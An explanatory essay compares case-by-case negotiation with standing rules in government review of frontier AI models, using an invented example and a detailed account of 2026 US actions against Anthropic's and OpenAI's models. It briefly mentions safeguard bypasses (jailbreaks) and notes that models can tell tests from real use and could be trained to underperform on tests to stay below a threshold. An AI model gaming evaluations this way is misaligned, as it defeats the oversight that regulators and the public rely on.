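# Emergency Bargaining and Standing Procedure in Government Review of Frontier AI Models

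## Two ways for a government to review an AI model

In a government review of a frontier AI model, public officials examine what a very capable AI system can do and what harm could follow if its developer offered it to the public. They can apply rules that a legislature or an agency wrote beforehand, as aviation and medicines regulators do, or they can negotiate directly with the company, case by case and often in a hurry, as US officials did with several models in 2026. The choice affects how fast officials can act, which terms each company gets, what officials learn about the model, and what everyone expects the next time.

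### Frontier models and the case for checking them early

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the capabilities of the best models available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing prose, programming a computer and answering chemistry questions. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines the term almost identically. Because the definition is relative, the list of frontier models changes as the best models improve. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other American developers.

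Legislators need a firmer definition than that. California's law, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk" but lets its developer argue otherwise. Such thresholds become outdated. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the Biden administration first adopted the figure in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Maldonado would have officials define the category by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. That would keep it current but leave companies less sure whether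 the law covers their models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, such as a cyberattack mounted with a model; malfunctions, in which the model does harm that nobody intended; and systemic effects, such as job losses. Pre-release review mostly concerns misuse and malfunction, and governments have two reasons to review for these before release instead of waiting for harm to occur. First, developers cannot readily predict a model's abilities before they build it, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Second, some releases are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least switch the model off.

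*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed risk assessments before release, with outsiders checking the results. One difficulty is what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and officials who wait may leave the public exposed. The tests have also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result before release is weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterward.

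After reviewing a model, officials can clear it, delay it for checks or repairs, restrict it to certain users or uses, or order the company to withdraw it. Restriction often means a staged release, in which a small group of customers gets the model first. Until recently, it was doubtful that anyone could force such steps on a developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published in April 2026, said that no institution could, but in June the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

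### Licences, rules, reasons and courts

A licence is permission that the law requires someone to have before doing a particular thing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sketches a possible licensing system for AI, in which a company would have to demonstrate safety, through testing and analysis, before it could train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. The proposal borrows from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and, separately, the right to manufacture copies, and from nuclear power, where a developer needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

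*The Administrative Procedure Act* (Administrative Law Review, 2025) describes two roles for US agencies, making general rules and deciding individual cases, which lawyers call adjudication. Writing the test that every company must pass is rulemaking, while deciding whether one company has passed it is adjudication. Negotiated review is unusual largely because the government decides a single case before anyone has written the test.

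The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both kinds of work. For most rules, an agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites public comments, answers them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation of its basis. According to Mark and Scher, a White House office may take up to 90 days to review the draft of an important rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complicated, and the White House office may take another 90 days to review the final text. Most rules take effect only after a further 30 days, according to a summary of the Act by the EPA, the federal environmental agency. With a 60-day comment period and the longest reviews, these steps take 270 days, not including the time spent drafting.

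Mark and Scher consider this far too slow for AI and want Congress to grant exemptions. But the 270 days are the time it takes to write a rule, or to rewrite it when the technology has changed. Once the rule exists, the agency can decide on a particular model as quickly as the rule allows. The Act also lets an agency skip public comment on military and foreign affairs functions, or when it finds "good cause", which can include an emergency. Agencies often use these exceptions. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that agencies had issued a third of federal rules without prior notice.

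A reasoned decision is one that the agency explains and can defend on the evidence. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in 1983, in a case the insurer State Farm had brought over car safety. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. An agency that restricted an AI model would have to cite what its testers found and explain why that finding justified that restriction.

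Judicial review lets courts hear complaints that an agency erred. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), judges ask whether the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it, acted reasonably, explained itself adequately and followed the required steps. They do not repeat the agency's tests. Dudley (2026), in *Happy 80th Birthday APA*, finds that the basic framework of notice, comment and reasons remains in place, although judges and presidents have changed much around it.

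### Five questions that separate the two systems

In emergency bargaining, officials and a company work out during a crisis what the company must do, with no existing rule that sets the standard or the steps. Under standing procedure, rules set in advance determine who must submit a model, what they must show, who decides, by when, and how to appeal. A standing emergency power falls between the two. It lets the government act fast, but the legislature has defined in advance what triggers the power, what standard applies, how long it lasts, and how its use is reviewed. These approaches can be compared on five questions.

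| Question | Emergency bargaining | Standing emergency power | Standing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The officials and the company in the room | The legislature, in broad terms; officials apply it | The legislature and an agency, usually after public comment |
| When? | During the crisis | Before the crisis | Before the particular model arrives |
| Is it published? | Often not, or only afterwards | Yes, though officials may keep some evidence secret | Yes |
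| Do like firms get like treatment? | If officials choose to give it | The same trigger covers all; officials choose when to use it | Yes, and a firm can complain if not |
| Can anyone challenge the decision? | In principle, but seldom in practice | Yes, usually once the order is in force | Yes, by appeal and then in court |

The bargaining column draws on *Transactional Administration* (Solomon and Zaring, 2018), a study by two law professors of the US government's habit of making policy through deals with companies. Solomon and Zaring note that during the 2008 financial crisis, the government disclosed its deals only after concluding them, so nobody could object beforehand. Challenging a deal afterwards is also hard, because a competitor that wasn't a party to it may lack the legal right to sue, and the company that signed it may fear reprisal.

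These are two ends of a scale, and most real arrangements fall somewhere between them. Standing procedures involve plenty of negotiation. A company applying for a licence will argue with the agency about which tests count and which conditions it can accept. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency work out a proposed rule with the affected parties, though the agency must still publish the result for comment and a court can still review it. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, the federal sourcebook on the subject, lists the 1990 act among the significant later laws. Bargaining, in turn, is rarely lawless. Solomon and Zaring found that officials making deals in 2008 looked for a "hook" in some statute, even where they skipped the usual process.

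The five questions can also have mixed answers for a single scheme. In its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House published a voluntary timetable for up to 30 days of government access to a model, but it left the threshold classified and gave companies no enforceable rights.

People who fear the political misuse of review disagree about whether informal or formal review is safer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that companies could share new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and the institute warned that a formal checkpoint would become a political tool for whoever held office next. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) took the June withdrawal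 as evidence that formal review is safer. He called the letter to Anthropic "standardless" and wrote that Congress should supply standards and a defined process. The institute's worry is serious, but it applies at least as much to informal power, which an administration can use against a company without having to publish a reason.

A standing emergency power is meant to let the government act quickly without improvising. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Medicines regulators already have a related power, emergency authorisation. The weak point of a standing power is the definition of what triggers it. If legislators define the trigger narrowly, it will not cover an emergency nobody foresaw, and if they define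 it loosely, officials will again have to decide the standard during the emergency.

### One invented model, reviewed twice

Imagine a company, Calder, that finishes a model called Heron in late February and plans to release it on 1 April. Heron is very good at finding flaws in software. Calder has trained it to refuse requests for attack code, but on 20 March an outside tester finds a phrasing that gets round the refusal.

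Under a standing procedure, Calder has known for two years that a model of this sort needs a licence. It files its test results on 1 March, and the agency has 60 days to decide. Agency staff run the published tests, and Heron passes because the tests were written before anyone had thought of this bypass. But the rule requires developers to report new findings, so Calder reports it. The agency proposes conditions in writing. Calder objects to some of them, and the two sides bargain for a week over what counts as a repair. On 30 April the agency issues its decision with reasons. Security firms may have Heron now, and the public may have it once the bypass fails in a share of attempts fixed by the rule. Calder thinks the agency has miscounted the attempts and appeals. In June a rival, Tarn, submits a similar model and must meet the same threshold.

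Without the rule, the tester telephones an official on 20 March. Two days later, officials from two departments ask Calder to hold the release and mention an old statute that might let them block it. Calder asks what would satisfy them. They have no figure to give, so the two sides work out an answer. Calder will repair this bypass, release the model first to a list of customers that the officials have seen, report any attacks, and give the government early access to its next model. These are negotiated commitments, meaning promises made to a regulator in return for permission. The limited release goes ahead on 2 April and the public one on 12 April. Nobody publishes the terms. Calder believes that one of them has nothing to do with the bypass, but accepts it because a lawsuit would last longer than the delay and Calder will need the same officials for its next model. When Tarn comes to the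 government in June, it meets different officials, who ask for something else.

Bargaining was faster here by more than two weeks, and it dealt directly with a flaw that the official tests had missed. Hospitals and banks that wanted to use Heron to find holes in their own systems got it sooner. But the public cannot tell whether the repair was good enough, because no standard for that was set before the talks began, and Tarn cannot tell what it will have to do. Different details would change the comparison. The second review could have gone badly if the officials had known less about software, as could the first if the agency had been short of staff.

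### What to compare, and the trouble with comparing

Four outcomes matter beyond Heron itself. The first is precedent, the effect of a decision on later ones. Tarn's lawyers may ask for Calder's terms, or officials may apply those terms to every company. The second is company incentives, because Calder may respond by telling officials more next time, or by looking less hard for flaws it would have to discuss. The third is capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated firms' interests and away from the public's, along with its opposite, extraction, in which officials use their leverage to obtain concessions unrelated to the risk. The fourth is the quality of the assessment, meaning whether the officials found out how dangerous Heron was.

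Negotiated review of AI models is too new to have much of a record on any of these. Finance, medicines and telecoms have longer records, but they need careful interpretation because officials bargain most when things are already going badly. Patients who have emergency surgery die more often than patients who book an operation months ahead, but that doesn't mean surgeons should refuse emergencies. Similarly, a bank may do badly after a hurried rescue because of the terms of the rescue, the panic, or the weakness that made the bank need rescuing. Bargaining can also look more effective than it was, because the last deal before a panic subsides will seem to have worked even if the panic was about to subside anyway.

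Courts in Delaware and New York declined to interfere when the government arranged the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. Solomon and Zaring read this as part of a pattern in which judges hold back during a crisis and reassert themselves later. A lack of successful legal challenges may therefore reflect judges' reluctance to intervene in a crisis as much as the legality of what the government did.

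A comparison of bargaining with standing procedure is fairer when one agency has used both on similar products in the same years. Promises that regulators extracted in calm conditions also offer a fairer test of bargaining, because no crisis can explain the results. Bargaining also has some defects in any circumstances, such as that a company cannot prepare for a standard that does not yet exist.

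Solomon and Zaring accept dealmaking in a financial crisis, when quick action is often worth the loss of process. They are much less willing to accept it in ordinary government, where they think its purpose becomes avoiding process. Frontier AI has features of both situations. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards can be an emergency, but new models arrive every few months, and officials can anticipate the next one.

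## How the United States negotiated its review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried both kinds of review within ten days. On 2 June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary procedure covering future models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took two models off the market the same evening. The order and the companies' announcements are public, and journalists have published much of the Commerce letters. News reports are the only evidence for the telephone calls, the motives and most of the bargaining. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, and some accounts conflict.

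### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

In April Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. It held Mythos back from wide release, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Selected organisations could use it for defence under Project Glasswing. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and defenders gain most if they get it first. So officials and companies argued as much about who should receive a model, and in what order, as about whether it should be released.

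Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies while they developed the approach behind the June order. That would put the start of the talks around 21 April. Anthropic, which expected the government to review its models, was therefore discussing the review with officials well before the order was signed.

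Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before they can be sold. Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft of the order and the final text ruled this out. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. Twelve days later, he signed a revised version without a ceremony. It reduced the maximum from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to be consulted.

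The companies thus did well in the first negotiation of the year, which was about the procedure itself. It is harder to say how much their lobbying contributed to the shorter window, since Trump's worry about China would also have been a reason to shorten it.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The tests would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company could ask whether a model it was developing crossed the threshold. If the model did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would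 receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not immediately before its public release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then everybody else. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. It also does not provide for what happens if officials dislike what they find, since it sets no passing standard, gives them no power to refuse a release and includes no appeal. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

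In a fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House contrasted the president's work "hand-in-hand" with industry with what it called the top-down regulation of the Biden years. It said the administration does not pick winners and losers. It also highlighted the order's provision that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing one.

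That clause limits only the new section, and a later part of the order preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Center for American Progress called the events of 12 June a stark contradiction of the order. They did contradict what a company would have expected after reading it, but the Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order had not restricted.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

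On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Government testers had already seen Fable. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved its deployment. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, from Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter, reported the weaker claim that Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". When no official is responsible for giving consent, a company can reasonably take silence for consent, and officials can just as reasonably deny later that they gave it. A licensing procedure would have produced a recorded decision.

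The government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found that they could get around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials. According to Transformer's account of the day, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users, with little explanation. Officials could not at first reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, but failed to persuade either Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent or National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Trump then approved export controls.

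Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review identified it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must, "until further notice", apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever that person was (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model to answer a foreigner's question counts as exporting it.

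The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick appears to have expected this. According to Transformer, he replied "That's the point" when Amodei objected that the controls meant the model could not be available at all.

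Officials have explained the action in several ways. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

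These reasons are compatible, but each calls for a different remedy. If the danger is foreign armies, Anthropic should screen its customers; if it is a jailbreak, the company should repair the safeguard; and if the government's own defences are weak, the company can do little except wait. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Without a written finding, it had to learn during the negotiations what the government would accept as a solution.

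Anthropic also disputed the danger. It reported that other public models, including weaker ones, could find the same software flaws. It argued that if so narrow a finding were generally enough to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new releases by any developer would stop. The company accepted that government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

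Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic itself had warned in April about Mythos's hacking ability, Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and someone had got past some of the safeguards within three days of launch. The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Officials who cannot yet tell how serious a flaw is may prefer to shut everything down for a week. These reasons support a short precautionary halt, but they do less to explain why the halt lasted until the two sides had agreed on promises about future models.

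Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government make the motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Transformer reported that Anthropic had also annoyed the White House by giving the South Korean operator SK Telecom access to Mythos without telling officials. Anthropic withdrew that access when officials asked. S&P Global (2026) later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, had testified that the June action did not go through interagency review and did not have to. Such a review would have left some record of how other departments weighed the danger.

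### What Anthropic agreed to

The talks started almost immediately. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and on Monday 15 June they met Commerce Department officials, with Cairncross and the head of CAISI, the department's testing office, taking part. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and on 18 June House members wrote to ask which legal authorities the department was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Transformer reported that by then, a week after the decision, the two sides were discussing common benchmarks for how serious a jailbreak is, which meant they were still working out the standard for that decision.

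Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He found that appropriate safeguards were in place and recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the right to change the list at any time.

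The order in which the two models were restored makes more sense if the concern was who might use them than if it was their raw hacking ability. Officials could approve a list of American organisations by name, but they could not do the same for every user of a public product.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter seen by Reuters, whose report appears in The Jerusalem Post as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to "work diligently" with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after it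 went offline.

In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. In its own post, Anthropic put more emphasis on a technical fix. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

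Anthropic listed four commitments of its own, in much more detail than the phrases in Lutnick's letter:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, the government gets expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shows them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
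- It sets up teams to work on shared government priorities and provides "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power, for government testing and research.
- It works with officials and rival companies towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The company described this list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, which makes it difficult to know which items resulted from the 18 days of export controls. Some of the early access would probably have happened anyway, since Anthropic had been collaborating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The computing power might have been a condition, a goodwill offer, or something Anthropic had already planned. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the promises in Lutnick's letter as given in exchange for lifting the controls.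 The connection is plain for those promises but not for the rest of the list.

The letter's commitment to report malicious activity is also easier to check than its commitment to diligence, which is a matter of opinion, judged by the official who can reimpose the controls. The promise about "future models" matters most. The dispute had been about two models already on sale, but Anthropic ended up accepting a continuing role for the government in releases it had not yet planned.

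Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They proposed to score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A jailbreak that unlocked only what weaker models already offered would score low on the first measure, so by Anthropic's account of the facts, a finding like Amazon's would not have justified a withdrawal. The government has not published its own scoring.

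### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to listed organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though it had planned to open the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". In its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government who the partners were.

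Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but added, in remarks carried by the Jerusalem Post, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Axios reported that OpenAI considered this kind of government review unsustainable. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

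No official has published a document showing what OpenAI had to demonstrate between 26 June and 8 July. The Center for American Progress attributes the episode to an implicit threat, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. That is plausible, and it would explain why OpenAI gave up nearly two weeks of general sales of a finished product when asked. OpenAI may also simply have followed a procedure it expected to become normal. The order of 2 June had described almost exactly this sequence, in which the government sees the model first and then a group of trusted partners receives it.

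Officials held back OpenAI's model a fortnight after the June letter, which suggests that the letter was not purely an act of hostility towards Anthropic. They evidently had a wider concern about models that were good at hacking. But OpenAI talked with officials before launch and kept control of its announcement, while Anthropic lost a product that its customers were already using. If the official's account is right, Anthropic's earlier refusal to pause may explain some of this difference. The public evidence does not show how much the older quarrel contributed.

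### The secret framework

The administration now had to turn these improvised arrangements into the framework the order required. By early July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). An announcement was possible within a week, but none came until 3 August, when the White House confirmed that it had met the 1 August deadline.

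The White House did not disclose the framework, the measures used in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not identify who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and by then groups from the left and the right were asking for its release.

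The tests themselves can reasonably be kept secret. A developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and so stay under the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. But the June order called for classifying only the benchmarking, not the framework, and details such as which companies take part, how long officials may take and who makes the decision would be of little use to an attacker.

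In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents and sue if an agency withholds them. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would have sped up the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

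The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not produce the key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office declined in a letter in early November to hand them over. An agency that withholds records in such a lawsuit usually has to supply an index listing each document and the legal exemption claimed for it. The index contains none of the withheld text, but it can show how many documents there are, who wrote them and when, and whether officials are claiming military secrecy, commercial confidentiality or the privacy of their own deliberations. A claim of commercial confidentiality would suggest that the framework contains particular companies' information or terms, while a claim of deliberative privacy would fit poorly with the announcement that the framework was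 final.

### The Accord, and the models that followed

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, with auditors from inside and outside the companies, and reported that the White House was considering whether to make the arrangement binding.

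The June order has government officials examine a model, while the Accord, as the press described it, has auditors and directors examine how a company manages its models. A company could pass such an audit with a dangerous model if it had followed its own controls, and it could fail with a harmless one. But an auditor who works with a company all year may notice problems that a 30-day test would miss, including problems with models that the company uses internally and never releases.

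Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for the companies at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology worked as intended, and that the layers of auditing were meant to supply it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described the agreement with a phrase that implies it was legally weak, though the signatories left room for later legislation. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

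On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. The auditors can use that month to learn how each company works, but they cannot yet tell it whether its controls are good enough under the Accord. The deadlines are still an improvement on September, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has met them.

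Much less is known about how the government reviewed the autumn's new models. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month. Because the government classified the threshold and withheld the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's director designated any of these models, or OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, as a covered frontier model, or what officials asked for if so. A quiet launch could mean either that the procedure had become routine and was working well or that officials had looked at very little.

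Companies also hold models back on their own initiative. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). When a model is released late or not at all, the cause may therefore be the government, the company, or a private conversation between them.

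The table lists the year's negotiations in chronological order. "Duration" means how long a restriction lasted or, if there was none, how far the arrangement had progressed by early December.

| Episode and date | Instrument | What the government asked for | What was conceded | Duration | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order, 2 June | Executive order setting up a voluntary framework | Up to 30 days' access to covered models before trusted partners get them | By the government: a window cut from the draft's 90 days, and a clause disclaiming licensing | No end date | Full text; the threshold is classified |
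| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | "Is informed" letter under export law | Withdrawal for all users, by telephone; then a licence for any export or foreign user | By Anthropic: a new safeguard, risk detection, reports of malicious activity, cooperation on future releases | Controls 18 days; Fable offline 19; Mythos back for listed users after 14 | Text of the first letter, through Bloomberg; quotations from the later ones; Anthropic's posts |
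| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Private request | A limited launch before the public one | By OpenAI: a preview for a small group whose names the government knew | 12 days until reported clearance | OpenAI's notice and Altman's remarks |
| Voluntary framework, about 1 August | Unpublished document | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Final since August; starting date undisclosed | Its existence; officials refused to release key records |
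| The Accord, 29 September | Voluntary agreement with six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | By the companies: safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Control standards due 31 January 2027 | The signing, the terms in outline and the deadlines |

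## Where the government's leverage came from, and whether it was lawful

Congress has never given an agency the power to license AI models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that President Trump invoked no statute in the June order, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without statutory authority. Yet Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI postponed the general release of another. Officials got these results by using powers Congress had granted for other purposes, or by letting companies assume they might use them.

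The government's leverage can work even when its legal case is weak, because a company has to count what it will lose before a court rules. Suppose refusing the government's terms costs a company $50 million a week and a court needs eight weeks to decide. Businesses can rarely recover lost sales from the federal government, so the company will do better to accept any terms that cost it less than $400 million, even if it is certain to win in court.

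### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing a list of items that need a licence. It can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which is confidential, binds only that company, and takes effect at once without public comment. The company must then stop the exports the letter covers, apply for a licence, and wait for the same department to decide. According to Rozenshtein, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

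Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited in its letter to Anthropic. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

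Neither provision closely fits the June action. The first covers certain countries, but Commerce restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could answer that a customer in a friendly country might pass the models' help to an unfriendly one, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the danger as diversion. The second provision applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process. The June action had no interagency review, though that may not matter if the first provision is enough alone.

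The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in Ohio hands a controlled blueprint to a Brazilian colleague, the rule treats it as an export to Brazil. The rule applies only if someone "releases" technology or source code, and the dispute over Fable is about whether answering a prompt counts as a release.

Fable runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Users send questions and get text back, but they never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill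 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That suggests House members thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

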